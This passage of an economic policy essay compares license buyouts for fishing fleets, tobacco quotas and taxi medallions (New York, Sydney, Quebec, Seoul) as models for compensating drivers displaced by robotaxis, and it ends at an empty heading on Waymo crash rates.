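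Lenders are responsible for part of the bubble in medallion prices and most of the ruin that followed. Drivers could not have bid $1 million without interest-only loans and full financing. If lenders had not also required personal guarantees, drivers could have handed over the medallion and kept their homes. It is uncertain how much of the peak price came from credit, because New York medallions are also worth more for another reason: more passengers hail cabs on the street there than in other American cities.

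Credit still seems to affect medallion prices. In citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025), Do told the council that defaulted medallions from the relief program resold for an average of about $135,000 and as much as $170,000, depending on whether a lender financed the purchase. Marblegate's average for all ordinary sales in 2024 was $104,423. Of 128 loans that licensed brokers arranged that year, none was interest-only, but 110 still included a confession of judgment, a risky term in which borrowers agree in advance that the lender can win a court judgment against them without a trial.

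Better lending rules would have prevented many of the drivers' bankruptcies but not the fall in medallion values. A city designing machine permits has to deal with both problems.

### Three rules for machine permits

The city should write a fixed end date into the permit itself, though owners will still ask for an extension. With five years left, a permit earning $40,000 a year is worth $177,000 if it ends on time and $800,000 if the city makes it permanent. Across the invented city's 1,000 drivers, that difference comes to $623 million, which gives them a strong reason to lobby. The city could weaken that incentive by raising the limit on machines a little each year, so that owners have less rent to defend by the end.

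A ban on selling the permit would keep investors out. It would also protect workers' savings when the rent falls, because nobody would have spent them on a permit, and there would be no later owners to be caught in the transitional gains trap. Restricting who may buy is not enough. New York's rules, published by American Legal Publishing, allow only people with no interest in any other medallion to buy an independent one, the kind meant for owner-drivers, yet drivers in that market still borrowed themselves into bankruptcy.

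Companies would look for ways around a ban on sales, such as paying a driver upfront for a ten-year lease, which is effectively a sale. To prevent this, the city could allow only leases of a year or so, with monthly payments. But robotaxi companies would pay less for permits they might lose in a year, and might hesitate to build depots. The city could avoid that by leasing the permits to companies itself for several years at a time and passing the money on to drivers each month.

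Nobody should be able to use the permit, or the payments from it, as security for a loan. An end date alone does not protect a borrower. Suppose a driver borrows $315,000 at 5% to buy a ten-year permit and uses the full $40,000 of yearly rent to repay the loan. If a new competitor eliminates the rent after three years, the driver has paid the lender $120,000 and still owes about $236,000. A driver who had received the same permit for free, and could not borrow against it, would have kept the $120,000 and would owe nothing.

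## Buying back fishing licenses and tobacco quotas

A machine permit pays workers gradually, out of rent that may shrink or disappear. A government can instead buy licenses from their holders and cancel them, which is called a buyout or, in the fishing industry, a buyback. Governments from Canada to Taiwan have used buyouts to shrink fishing fleets, and the United States used one in 2004 to end its limits on growing tobacco.

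Fishing fleets often grow too large for the fish stock. Each owner has a reason to reach the fish before the others do, so owners buy bigger engines and better electronics, which raises costs and shrinks the stock. If some boats leave permanently, the rest catch more on each trip, and their owners can use the extra income to pay for the buyout.

### What the government buys, and at what price

A government needs a register of licenses and a limit on new ones before it starts a buyback, according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* (Groves and Squires, 2007), a survey of programs around the world. Without the limit, new boats replace the ones it bought. The government then decides who may sell. In New England, owners had to show that at least 65% of their fishing revenue came from groundfish (species such as cod that live near the seabed) in three of the four years from 1991 to 1994.

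Most programs set the price by reverse auction. Owners bid the amount they would accept, and the government takes the best offers until the money runs out. Because boats differ, the result depends on how the government ranks the bids.

Suppose boat A lands $400,000 of fish a year and its owner asks for $400,000. Boat B is the same length but lands only $100,000, and its owner asks for $150,000. A government that ranks bids by price per dollar of yearly catch would buy A first, at $1.00 compared with $1.50 for B. A government that ranks them by price per meter of boat would buy B first. With $1.2 million, the first government could buy three boats like A and remove $1.2 million of yearly catch, while the second could buy eight like B and remove $800,000.

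The government also has to decide what the seller gives up. Under the general US rule, *Fisheries assistance programs; fishing capacity reduction program*, owners surrender either the permit alone or both the permit and the boat. If they surrender the boat, they must scrap it or accept a restriction on its title that bars it from fishing. An owner who sells only the permit can take the boat to another fishery. The seller's catch history also matters because governments often allocate later fishing rights by past catch.

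Taxpayers have paid for most fishing buyouts. In a few, the boats that stayed repaid a loan.

### The Pacific groundfish buyout

The federal government declared the West Coast groundfish fishery a disaster in 2000, and in 2003 Congress authorized a $46 million buyout of trawlers, boats that drag a net through the water. The buyout excluded ships that catch and process whiting at sea (Federal Register, 2003).

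NMFS, the federal fisheries agency, took bids from August 4 to August 29, 2003. It scored each bid by dividing it by the boat's average yearly revenue from groundfish, Dungeness crab and pink shrimp in its three best years from 1998 to 2001. Owners of 108 boats bid a total of $59.8 million. The agency accepted the 91 lowest-scoring bids, which totaled $45.7 million, or about $502,000 a boat. It stopped there because the next bid would have exceeded the budget, according to NMFS's *Fishery conservation and management*.

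The sellers gave up 239 permits, including 121 for crab and shrimp, and their boats could never fish commercially again. These boats had earned 40% of all trawlers' revenue in 2002, according to the most recent evaluation, *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026).

Taxpayers contributed $10 million, and the government lent the industry the other $36 million for 30 years. The remaining groundfish trawlers owed $28.4 million of the loan, at 6.97% interest, and paid 5% of the value of their catch toward it. Crab and shrimp boats owed the rest. The industry voted on the debt after the auction, when everyone knew how much fishing would disappear, and more than 85% approved.

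The fleet owed this debt collectively, and a boat that had a bad year paid a smaller fee, which protected individual owners in a way that New York's medallion loans did not. *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (Holland, Steiner and Warlick) adds that lenders are generally unwilling to finance the full cost of buying fishing quota, so without the buyout, larger firms with cheaper credit might have bought most of the quota.

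Interest on the loan began to build up in March 2004, but the agency could not collect fees until September 2005, Saving Seafood (2020) reported. From 2006 to 2010 the trawlers' fees covered the interest but did not reduce the debt, which had grown to more than $32.5 million by 2011. Higher fee income then began to reduce it. In 2020, under an act of Congress, the agency cut the principal by $5.9 million, which brought the taxpayers' contribution to $15.9 million. The trawlers still owed $9.8 million in March 2023, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023). Crab and shrimp boats had finished paying by 2017, and the trawlers' fee has been 2.25% since January 2025, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*.

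### What the remaining boats gained

Strabo and colleagues compared trawlers in ports that lost much of their fleet with trawlers in ports that lost little. Eureka, California, lost boats that had earned 61% of its groundfish revenue, while San Francisco lost 15%. For each percentage point of revenue that left a port, the remaining trawlers there earned 1.4% more a year. At the average loss of 27.7%, their revenue rose by 47%, and the gain lasted until the government changed the rules in 2011. The remaining trawlers caught more on each trip but did not make more trips.

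After subtracting the fees and estimated fuel, wages and other running costs, Strabo and colleagues put the gain at $23.9 million over seven years, or $4.66 for each dollar of fees. The estimate covers the 70 trawlers that fished every year from 1994 to 2010. There was no clear effect when boats that fished on and off were included. Revenue had also been falling before 2003 in the ports that later lost the most boats. Strabo and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low, which is right if the decline would have continued, but the estimate is too high if those ports were about to recover anyway. A similar pattern among crab boats, which lost competitors in different ports, makes a coincidence less likely.

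The trawlers all paid the same percentage fee, but those in the ports with the largest losses gained an average of $596,000 each over the seven years, while those in ports that lost less than 10% ended up $10,000 worse off.

Holland and colleagues found a larger mismatch after 2011, when the government divided the trawl catch into individual quotas. The remaining boats received the shares that would have gone to the retired boats. The retired boats had accounted for less than 6% of past whiting catch, against about 40% for several other species. From 2011 to 2014, whiting boats paid an average of $1.87 million a year in fees for extra quota worth $0.57 million, while other groundfish boats paid $1.44 million a year for quota worth $3.51 million. The fee was charged to whoever landed the fish, so an owner who leased out the extra quota did not pay it directly. Holland and colleagues suggest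 charging quota owners instead.

Whether the fleet as a whole came out ahead depends on which costs are counted. The extra quota brought in $5.25 million a year after running costs, more than the $3.31 million in fees, but only $2.37 million after fixed costs such as equipment. Its market value was $4.08 million, also more than the fees. Holland and colleagues conclude that the buyout probably paid for itself, since the extra fish did not require a proportional increase in equipment.

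### Why many fishing buyouts fail

*Do fishing vessel buyback programs work* (Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates, 1999) reviewed earlier programs in several countries and concluded that buyouts are generally not an effective way to solve the problems they target. One reason is that other boats can replace the ones bought, as happened in New England. The government bought 79 groundfish boats there for $23 million in the late 1990s, according to *Shrinking the Fleet* in Fishermen's Voice. Owners of unused permits then started to fish. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 62 such boats in its June 2000 report *Commercial Fisheries*. They had replaced as much as two-thirds of the fishing capacity the government had bought.

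At that rate, the $23 million permanently removed the equivalent of about 26 boats, at a cost of roughly $870,000 each instead of $290,000. In 2001 the government spent another $9.6 million buying 245 permits to reduce the number of unused ones. GAO found that nine sellers had become mainly lobster fishermen, and Groves and Squires report that several used the money to buy new boats and return to fishing.

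An auction tends to attract the owners with the least to give up. Groves and Squires found that the boats governments bought were often older and less productive, and that many of the sellers were near the end of their careers and would soon have left without payment. Ranking bids by catch, as the Pacific program did, reduces this problem but leaves idle permits in circulation. Buying idle permits doesn't reduce fishing at first, but it keeps them from being used later, as they were in New England. A government with a small budget can't easily buy both active and idle permits.

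Owners who stay can also use their profits, or a buyout payment for a spare license, to make their remaining boats more powerful. In Australia's South East Trawl Fishery, operators apparently sold unused licenses and invested the money in the boats they were still using. The Pacific program avoided much of this because the government announced in 2003 that it would base future quotas only on catches up to that year, so expanding later would not increase an owner's share.

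Buyouts can encourage the investment they are supposed to reverse. Suppose an investor considers paying $200,000 for a boat and license that could fall in value to $50,000. If the investor expects the government to buy them back for $150,000, the possible loss drops from $150,000 to $50,000. Owners come to expect this after repeated buyouts, and British Columbia has held five for its salmon fleet. In Norway, according to an anecdotal account in Groves and Squires, boat owners planned to finance a buyout themselves but shelved the idea when they learned that the government would pay.

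Australia's northern prawn fishery used a different method, fractional licensing. To keep fishing, each boat owner had to buy 30% of the boat's license units from other owners, so those who stayed paid those who left. Giving each taxi driver half of a machine permit would work the same way, since a robotaxi company would have to pay two drivers for every car. The government doesn't have to guess the right price, but buyers have to find their own money.

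### Crew members who own no license

The Pacific program paid permit holders and vessel owners (NOAA 2003). Deckhands on the 91 retired boats could not bid because they had no permit or vessel to sell. Groves and Squires found that crew are usually ineligible for payment even when taxpayers fund the buyout. Crew on the remaining boats may gain, because they usually earn a share of the catch, but those on the retired boats lose their jobs.

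Two Italian buyouts were exceptions because they also paid crew members. When Italy shrank its clam fleet, it paid €130,000 for each boat and €6,500 to each crew member who quit clam dredging. Paying a crew of four adds €26,000, or 20%, to the cost of buying out a boat. In Italy's swordfish buyout, crew members could claim one allowance for leaving fishing altogether or a different one for switching to other gear or another industry.

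Most New York taxi drivers are in the crew's position, since they lease a medallion or drive for an app. An auction that buys medallions would pay them nothing, so the city would have to add a separate payment for drivers. The Italian clam program shows that such a payment can be simple to design, but €6,500 is a small payment for losing a job.

### The 2004 tobacco buyout

The US government compensated both owners and workers when it ended its tobacco program. Since 1938 it had supported tobacco prices by limiting how much farmers could sell, and it attached the right to sell, called a quota, to particular farms. Some quota owners grew tobacco themselves, while others had someone else grow it. By 2004 a quota was an asset much like a taxi medallion, and ending the program would destroy its value.

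U.S. Congress' *Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004* (2004) created separate contracts for quota owners and growers. Owners received $7 for each pound of their farm's 2002 quota, and active growers received $3 a pound, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Someone who both owned a quota and grew tobacco could collect both payments. The payments totaled about $9.6 billion, made in ten equal yearly installments.

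On a farm with a quota of 10,000 pounds, an owner who did not grow tobacco received $7,000 a year for ten years, and the grower received $3,000 a year. These payments totaled $70,000 and $30,000, but at a discount rate of 5% they were worth about $55,000 and $24,000 at the start. Recipients who wanted the money sooner could sell their contracts to a bank for a smaller lump sum. This left them with no debt, unlike a driver who borrowed against a taxi medallion and could still owe money after the income from it ended.

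Manufacturers and importers of tobacco products paid for the buyout through a government charge. They also stood to gain, since ending price supports would make American tobacco cheaper. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, had endorsed a buyout before Congress acted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*.

Under the Federal Register's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (2005), the rule that put the law into effect, a government corporation owed recipients the money under contract, regardless of how much the charge on companies brought in or when they paid it. The rule based owners' payments on each farm's 2002 quota, so a later increase in the quota did not raise the payment. But the money went to whoever owned the farm on October 22, 2004, the day the law was signed, so someone who had bought the farm since 2002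 could collect it.

The tobacco buyout avoided several problems of the fishing buybacks. Everyone eligible received a fixed rate, so there was no auction for the least active owners to win. The government abolished the quotas, so the remaining growers had no limit to defend and no reason to expect a second buyout. But Congress still set a rate per pound for quota owners that was more than twice the rate for growers.

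### Fish stocks and driverless cars

Fishing buyouts are part of a limit that governments have good reason to keep permanently. Once one boat catches a fish, other boats can't catch it and it can't reproduce, so unlimited fishing can destroy the stock. A robotaxi trip uses up nothing comparable. It takes road space, but so does a taxi with a driver. A limit on robotaxis is useful for raising compensation or slowing job losses, and it should end once it has done that. The tobacco buyout is therefore the better model, since it ended a limit and compensated people for losing it.

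The two cases also differ in who can afford to pay. When a trawler leaves, the other trawlers catch its fish, so their owners can repay a loan. In the invented city, if a robotaxi takes over a departing driver's 5,000 trips a year, the remaining drivers gain nothing. The company saves $8 a trip, or $40,000 a year, so any charge should fall on the company, as it did on the cigarette makers.

An auction could reveal differences in drivers' losses that the city can't observe. A driver who expects to find a good job soon would ask for less than one who doesn't. Owners of fishing boats could refuse to sell and keep fishing, which gave them some bargaining power. But if the city allows unlimited robotaxis and the fare falls to $12, a driver who refuses to sell has a license but no income from it. That driver might accept a few hundred dollars, regardless of the size of the loss. The city would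 have to hold the auction before robotaxis arrived, or guarantee that drivers who didn't sell could keep working.

A buyback of taxi medallions would also face the problem of idle licenses. In New York, an auction that accepted the lowest prices would probably first buy medallions that owners had put in storage, spending public money without helping anyone who was still driving. Ranking bids by recent trips, as the Pacific program ranked them by catch, would direct the money to working cabs.

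Paying drivers before the robotaxis have earned much would require a loan, and fishing buyouts show that such loans can go unpaid. The Bering Sea crab industry borrowed $97.4 million for a buyout, with a separate debt for each fishery. The golden king crab fleet repaid all of its debt. The St. Matthew blue king crab fleet had repaid none of its $5.7 million by January 2023, and interest had nearly doubled the debt to $11.2 million, according to NOAA Fisheries' *BSAI Crab Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023). Even a loan that is repaid can be expensive. The pollock fleet finished repaying $75 million in 2020, after paying another $72 million in interest, NOAA Fisheries' *American Fisheries Act Pollock Buyback Program* reports.

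A city that promised drivers fixed payments would bear the same risk if robotaxis arrived late or in small numbers. It could reduce the risk by starting each driver's payments only when that driver lost work, so that total payments grew with the robotaxi business. In the invented city, a charge of $2 on each robotaxi trip would pay every driver $13,000 a year once robotaxis had replaced them all, and the fare would drop by $2 when the payments ended. If some drivers leased their licenses, the city would also have to set separate rates for owners and drivers, as Congress did for tobacco, and paying owners more would leave less for drivers.

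## Buying out taxi licenses, from ride-hailing to driverless cars

Taxi licenses (called medallions in some places) lost much of their value when Uber and similar apps let drivers carry passengers without one. Some governments then compensated license owners, as the United States had done for owners of tobacco quotas. Robotaxis could erode the licenses' remaining value, and South Korea's central bank has proposed buying out license owners before robotaxis arrive.

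| Place | Payment to license owners | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | A$20,000 per license, then A$150,000 in Sydney and A$40,000 to A$195,000 elsewhere | Levy on every trip, A$1 at first and now A$1.20 |
| Victoria | A$100,000 for the first license, A$50,000 for each of up to three more | Levy on every trip, now A$1.20 |
| Quebec | About C$116,000 per license on average | The provincial government, partly repaid by a charge on rides |
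| Massachusetts | None | 5 cents of a 20-cent charge on app rides, for the taxi industry |

### Levies in Australia and Massachusetts

New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, legalized ride-hailing in late 2015. A taxi license there had been worth A$367,000 in 2014, and the state offered owners A$20,000 for each one, according to Startup Daily. The state promised up to A$250 million in assistance but paid or committed a little over A$145 million, Transport for NSW reported. In 2018 it began charging A$1 on every taxi and rideshare trip to cover the cost of the assistance.

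Just before the pandemic, a license sold for around A$70,000. In 2022 the government decided to remove the limit on taxi numbers and offered A$100,000 for each Sydney license. An owner could claim no more than A$600,000, according to the Newcastle Herald. The industry rejected the offer. Fordham reported in *Passenger levy raised to fund taxi plate compensation* that some owners outside Sydney would have received as little as A$25,000.

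In November 2022 the government raised the Sydney payment to A$150,000 and offered between A$40,000 and A$195,000 elsewhere, The New Daily (2022) reported. The governing NSW Nationals called this their final offer. It raised total funding from A$145 million to A$905 million, according to The Greek Herald's *NSW taxi licence owners receive first cash payments*. The NSW Point to Point Transport Commission told owners that nobody could sell or transfer a taxi license from February 2023.

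A Sydney owner who received both payments for one license got A$170,000, which is 46% of the 2014 price but more than twice the price just before the pandemic. Long-standing owners could reasonably call this too little, and they complained that the state had promoted licenses as a safe investment and sold some for more than A$400,000. But the payments did not depend on what the owner had paid for the license, so an investor who bought one for A$70,000 in 2019 and met the eligibility rules would have more than doubled the money.

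New South Wales paid taxi license owners up front and is still recovering the money from passengers through a levy of A$1.20 per trip. The levy had raised A$259 million by June 2022, so the state still needed A$646 million, which would take about 540 million more trips. Owners and drivers do not bear the risk that people will take fewer rides. According to Transport for NSW, the levy ends on December 31, 2030, or sooner if it raises the full amount.

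The state introduced the levy for a maximum of five years and has extended it repeatedly as the package grew. Uber calls the levy a tax on passengers and has asked the state to write an end date into law. Taxi passengers also pay it, so taxi trips help fund the taxi industry's own compensation.

Victoria paid less per license to owners who had several. It gave A$100,000 for an owner's first license and A$50,000 for each of up to three more, so an owner with four received A$62,500 per license and an owner with 20 received A$12,500. Under the same rule in New York, a driver with one medallion would get 40% as much as Marblegate, an investment fund with more than 2,000. Victoria also set up a Taxi Reform Fairness Fund, whose payments appear in the Australian Taxation Office's *Taxi industry assistance payments and passenger levies*. The state's levy covers every taxi, hire car and rideshare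 trip that starts there, and has been A$1.20 per trip since July 2024, according to State Revenue Office Victoria's *Commercial passenger vehicle service levy (current rates)* (2026).

Massachusetts's 2016 law charged only the app companies, at 20 cents a trip, and reserved 5 cents of that to help taxi and livery businesses modernize and train workers. Even 100 million app rides a year would raise only $5 million for this purpose. Medallion owners in Boston received no payment for the value their medallions had lost.

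### Quebec pays back the purchase price

Quebec limited the number of taxis in each region, and owners could sell, lease, mortgage and bequeath their licenses. Before Uber arrived in October 2014, the average license was worth C$160,861 and all licenses together were worth about C$1.2 billion, which implies roughly 7,500 licenses. These figures come from Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Demande d'autorisation d'appel* (2026), a court filing by the owners' lawyers. Twenty-seven percent of owners leased out their license and did not drive the cab themselves.

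Quebec let Uber operate legally from September 2016 under a pilot project with lighter rules. A 2019 law abolished taxi licenses, effective a year later. The government had paid owners C$250 million in 2018 for the fall in the licenses' market value. It based later payments on the price each owner had originally paid, without adjusting for inflation.

By March 2026 the government had paid C$873 million, according to Langlois' *Taxi-owner permits* (2026), a law firm's account of the case. That averages about C$116,000 per license, or 72% of a license's value before Uber. From 2021 the province also added 90 cents to each ride to recover part of the cost.

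The purchase-price formula hurt people who had owned a license longest. Under it, an owner who paid C$30,000 in 1980 would get C$30,000, while one who paid C$160,000 in 2013 would get C$160,000 for an identical license. Consumer prices in Canada roughly tripled between 1980 and 2019, so the early buyer's C$30,000 would buy only about a third of what it did in 1980. Many early buyers were old and had counted on selling or leasing the license to pay for retirement.

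There is still a good argument for the formula. The early buyer collected income from a scarce license for almost 40 years, while the later buyer paid up front for future income and may have borrowed to do so. If a government pays both of them market value, it compensates the early buyer for future rent that riders would have had to pay. Adjusting the purchase price for inflation would have addressed the strongest complaint. The early buyer would have received about C$90,000, still less than the later buyer.

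Drivers who had never owned a license received nothing under either formula. Trudel Johnston & Lespérance's *Loss of value of taxi permits* points to a separate class action, against Uber, for drivers who lost income.

### Whether a government must pay

Dama Metellus, who owned a taxi license, sued Quebec on behalf of all owners. They asked for a further C$309 million, the difference between the licenses' 2014 value and what the government had paid. In June 2024 Justice Silvana Conte ruled that the province had taken their property and had not paid enough for it, Global News (2024) reported. She awarded C$144 million plus interest, valuing the licenses as of September 2016, when the pilot project began. That date excluded most of the loss from the two years when Uber operated illegally.

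Quebec's Court of Appeal overturned the award on March 25, 2026. According to Langlois, the court found that the government regulated the licenses so extensively that they were closer to a privilege than to property. Even if they were property, the court reasoned, owners could still run a taxi, so the law had removed a monopoly but not every reasonable use of the licenses. It also found that an expropriation must give the government or the public some benefit from the property, and that the province gained none from abolishing the licenses.

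The owners' lawyers reply that after 2019 anyone who met the requirements could run a taxi, so license owners kept nothing that other people lacked. They also warn that if heavy regulation stops a license from being property, production quotas and patents may lose protection too. This warning applies most strongly to assets like quotas, whose value also comes from a limit the government sets.

Metellus applied to the Supreme Court of Canada on May 25, 2026, according to the court's docket for *Dama Metellus v. Attorney General of Quebec* (2026). By September, the court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

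American owners have fared no better. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and medallion owners argued that letting Uber operate amounted to taking their property. Wyman lists rulings up to early 2017 that rejected this claim from owners in Chicago, Milwaukee, Boston, Cambridge, Newark and New York, as well as in Georgia and Florida. Suits in Miami and Philadelphia, and one by a New York lender, were still undecided.

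In the Chicago case, a federal appeals court reasoned in 2016 that a license to operate in a market carries no right to be free from competition, just as a coffee shop's license does not let its owner stop a tea shop from opening. The taxi owners still had their medallions and could pick up passengers on the street. They had lost only the high price that came from having few competitors. The court also rejected the argument that it was unconstitutional to regulate taxis more strictly than app cars.

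The reasoning in the Chicago case also applies to robotaxis. If a city let driverless cars compete and left medallions in force, medallion owners would have a weak legal claim to compensation. Canceling the medallions would be legally riskier, because the American cases were about new competition, not cancellation. Under the Quebec court's test, a city that canceled medallions and then sold permits for driverless cars would also be more exposed to claims than one that only opened the market, because it would profit from the change.

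Holders of machine permits could bring the same kind of lawsuit when the permits end. The lawyers for Quebec's taxi license owners concede that the legislature could have ruled out any further payment with one clear provision. The minister proposed such a provision the day before the 2019 law passed, then withdrew it. A city that issues machine permits could state in the law and on each permit that the permit will expire without compensation.

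The rulings also let a city choose whom to compensate. If medallion owners had a constitutional right to the lost value, the city would have to pay them first, and drivers who lease cabs or work for apps would compete for what was left.

### Which owners have a fair claim

The law rarely requires governments to compensate taxi license owners, so the case for doing so has to rest on efficiency or fairness. Wyman sees only a fairness case, and only for some owners. As with fishing buybacks, the prospect of compensation encourages risky purchases. If New York had always repaid medallion owners for losses, lenders would have had even less reason to ask whether a taxi could earn enough to justify a $1 million price.

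The best economic argument for paying permit owners is that it can end a harmful limit sooner. In the invented city, a limit of 5 million robotaxi trips costs $8 million a year in rides that people don't take. If permit owners could keep the limit for ten more years, persuading them to accept its end now could save the city $80 million. Paying them would then be worthwhile even if they had no fair claim, as long as the cost of raising the money was less than the saving. But paying also rewards whoever is best at blocking reform, and drivers without licenses usually have less power to do that.

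Wyman considers two fairness arguments, one about reliance and one about distribution. Reliance matters most when the government sold the license. In February 2014 New York auctioned 168 medallions at a minimum of $650,000 each and received 297 bids. A driver from Bangladesh and a partner paid $910,013 for one, which the driver expected to finance his retirement. By the end of that year, 58 bidders had backed out of purchases worth $47 million.

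That driver had a much better claim than someone who received a medallion decades earlier or a fund that bought one after the crash. The city had taken his money while Uber was already operating. A fair payment would depend on what each owner paid, when, to whom, and how much income the license had since produced. Quebec based its payments only on the purchase price, and New South Wales based them mostly on location.

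The distributional concern is who can bear the loss. A retired driver whose license was their only savings needs the money more than a company with 50 cabs. Victoria paid less for additional licenses, which roughly accounts for this difference without examining each household's finances.

A limit on competitors raises the value of every license, so it doesn't allow such distinctions. That supports Wyman's preference for cash. The public can also see and debate the cost of cash payments, while the cost of a limit is hidden in fares.

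### The Bank of Korea's plan for Seoul

Taxis in South Korea belong either to individual drivers or to companies that employ drivers. In Seoul, about 49,000 of roughly 70,000 taxis are individually owned, each under a personal license that the owner-driver can sell. A quota limits the number of licenses. A buyout could therefore reach a much larger share of working drivers there than in New York, though company drivers would have no license to sell.

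On September 2, 2025, the Bank of Korea published a report by Noh Jin-Young and three colleagues that recommends allowing robotaxis while paying taxi drivers to leave the business, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Taxis Blocked by Regulations, Lagging Far Behind US and China*. A public fund would buy taxi licenses at a price drivers would accept, then cancel them. Drivers could also buy shares in robotaxi companies cheaply. The plan would begin in small and medium-sized cities.

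The Bank estimated that 7,000 robotaxis, equal to 10% of Seoul's taxis, would benefit riders by about 160 billion won a year, or 23 million won (very roughly $16,000) per robotaxi.

Robert Atkinson and Sejin Kim wrote in The Korea Times (2026) that local governments have recently offered owners 95 million to 110 million won to give up a license. At those prices, 7,000 licenses would cost 665 billion to 770 billion won, or 4.2 to 4.8 years of the riders' gain. If the fund borrowed the money at 5%, the gain would cover the cost and interest in about five years.

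The government would need to collect some of the riders' gains for the fund. To repay the price of one license over ten years at 5% interest, it would have to charge each robotaxi 12 million to 14 million won a year, a little over half of the riders' gain. For a car that makes 10,000 trips a year, that is 1,200 to 1,400 won a trip, or about a dollar. Riders would still be better off by the Bank's numbers.

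But canceling 7,000 licenses could shrink the gain if the Bank based its estimate on adding robotaxis to the existing fleet, because removing one taxi for each robotaxi would leave riders with fewer extra rides. If each robotaxi provided as many rides as two taxis, 7,000 of them would still take business from the remaining drivers. The fund would have to buy 14,000 licenses, for 1.3 trillion to 1.5 trillion won, to keep the total number of rides the same. Riders would then gain mainly from lower fares or better service.

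The government has to decide whether the buyout should protect only drivers who sell or also those who stay. If one license is bought for each robotaxi, drivers who sell receive the full price, but those who stay face more competition. Drivers also have a reason to sell early, because their licenses will be worth less once the robotaxis are running.

### Why Korea's earlier buybacks stayed small

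Korean law already provided for a buyout. The Passenger Transport Service Act requires companies that run ride services through apps to contribute to a fund, which the government can use to reduce the number of taxis. Noh acknowledged that the fund had bought few licenses because it had little money.

This is because a company may run cars without taxi licenses only with government approval, under strict conditions. Officials must consider reductions in the number of taxis when they decide how many cars to allow. ITIF's *Korea Needs to Fix Mobility Market Before Robotaxis Arrive* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors lighter regulation of technology, adds that companies face minimum fleet sizes and case-by-case decisions.

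With few new companies, the fund collects little money and can buy few licenses. The number of taxis then barely falls, which gives officials a reason to keep new companies out. Suppose each car run by an app company contributed 5 million won a year. A fleet of 400 cars would raise 2 billion won a year, enough to buy about 20 licenses at 100 million won each. Buying 7,000 licenses over ten years would require contributions from 14,000 cars.

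Noh proposes letting in more companies and allowing the fund to grow with them. The Bank's report proposes relaxing the quota and either deleting the rule about taxi reductions or giving it less weight. It also raises the possibility of making robotaxis a separate legal category. The plan still has a timing problem, since drivers want payment before the robotaxis arrive and contributions come only afterward. New South Wales solved this by paying owners before it had collected most of the levy. Korea's government could do the same if it accepted the risk that robotaxis spread slowly.

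A buyback fund also competes with drivers who want to buy licenses, and an owner has no reason to sell to the fund if a driver offers more. Raising the fund's offer attracts sellers but also raises the price of all the remaining licenses, because buyers will expect the fund to buy them later.

### Drivers' resistance and progress in 2026

Korean taxi drivers have strong reasons to distrust promises about new technology, and they have won most of their fights so far. In 2018 and 2019 their unions organized mass protests against a carpool service from Kakao, the country's largest messaging company, and several drivers died by suicide. In 2020 the National Assembly changed the law to stop Tada, a popular service that offered vans with drivers through an app. The unions argued that such services took taxi work without paying for a license.

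That argument is more persuasive for owner-drivers who paid around 100 million won for a license than for the taxi industry as a whole. A ban protects the license's value without payment from the government, so a buyout at market price gives an owner little extra unless robotaxis seem likely to arrive anyway. Company drivers have less to gain from the Bank's plan because they own no license, and cheap shares would help only those who could afford them.

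Bank of Korea governor Rhee Chang-yong told a parliamentary audit in October 2025 that continued delay could leave drivers worse off when robotaxis finally came (*In Structural Reform, It Is Important to Start Implementing Even Small Ideas*, The Asia Business Daily, 2025). He backed the fund and trials. Sydney's experience supports this warning, since license owners there kept their permits while ride-hailing grew, and their price fell by about 80% before the state made its main offer.

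But the governor's argument works only if the government pays a price that reflects the license's value before robotaxis. If drivers expect the fund to pay the market price at the time of the buyout, each trial that makes robotaxis look more likely will cut their compensation, and they will oppose the trials. The government could avoid this by fixing the price in advance, as Congress did when it based tobacco payments on quotas from an earlier year.

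Korea aims to have cars in commercial use by 2027 that can drive without human help in defined settings. In April 2026, nearly eight months after the Bank's report, Atkinson and Kim still described a closed market and buybacks too small to matter. They cited New South Wales and Massachusetts as models for pairing new competition with support for taxis. Only the New South Wales levy raised enough for a buyout on the scale the Bank proposes.

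### Shares in robotaxi companies and a start in smaller cities

One advantage of selling drivers discounted shares instead of paying them cash is that the compensation grows with the harm. If robotaxis succeed, drivers lose more fares, but their shares rise in value. A driver who buys 10 million won of shares for 2 million won immediately gains 8 million won on paper. If the company's value later grows fivefold, the shares will be worth 50 million won.

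The protection fails if drivers own shares in one company and lose their work to another. The Bank wants domestic robotaxi companies to share their profits because government support would help those companies grow. But only one Korean company ranked among the world's top 20 in autonomous driving in 2024, and Noh warned that Korea could end up adapting its cars to foreign software. Drivers could then lose their work to a foreign company while their Korean shares became worthless. A fund that held shares in every company with a machine permit would reduce that risk, though foreign companies might refuse to sell shares cheaply.

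Shares would also pay too late for many drivers. Noh suggested postponing profit-sharing until the companies make money, which could be years after the first robotaxis enter service. A driver who loses work in the first year needs cash, so shares can supplement a buyout but can't replace it.

The Bank chose to start in smaller cities because of their public transportation, their testing conditions and the fund's limited size. Buying 10% of the personal licenses in a city with 500 would cost about 5 billion won at 100 million won each, compared with about 490 billion won for 10% of Seoul's. The national budget could easily finance the smaller purchase, and a mistake in the price or the eligibility rules would cost little to correct.

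A smaller start doesn't make each license more affordable, however. If the fund buys one license for every robotaxi, 50 robotaxis must repay 50 licenses, and each needs as many paying trips as a car in Seoul would. Robotaxis in a small city may carry fewer passengers, which would raise the charge per trip or lengthen the repayment. The trial could therefore lose money even if the same plan would pay for itself in Seoul, so the government would need to judge it on whether drivers accepted the price and found other work, as well as on whether the fund broke even.

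## What delay costs in safety and service

The Bank of Korea's governor warned that delay could hurt taxi drivers, and it can also hurt passengers. While a city limits machine permits, some people who would have chosen a driverless car have to use one with a human driver instead. If the driverless car would have been safer, cheaper or quicker to arrive, those passengers are worse off each year the limit lasts, and the city has to weigh that loss against the money the limit raises for drivers.

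### How often Waymo's cars crash

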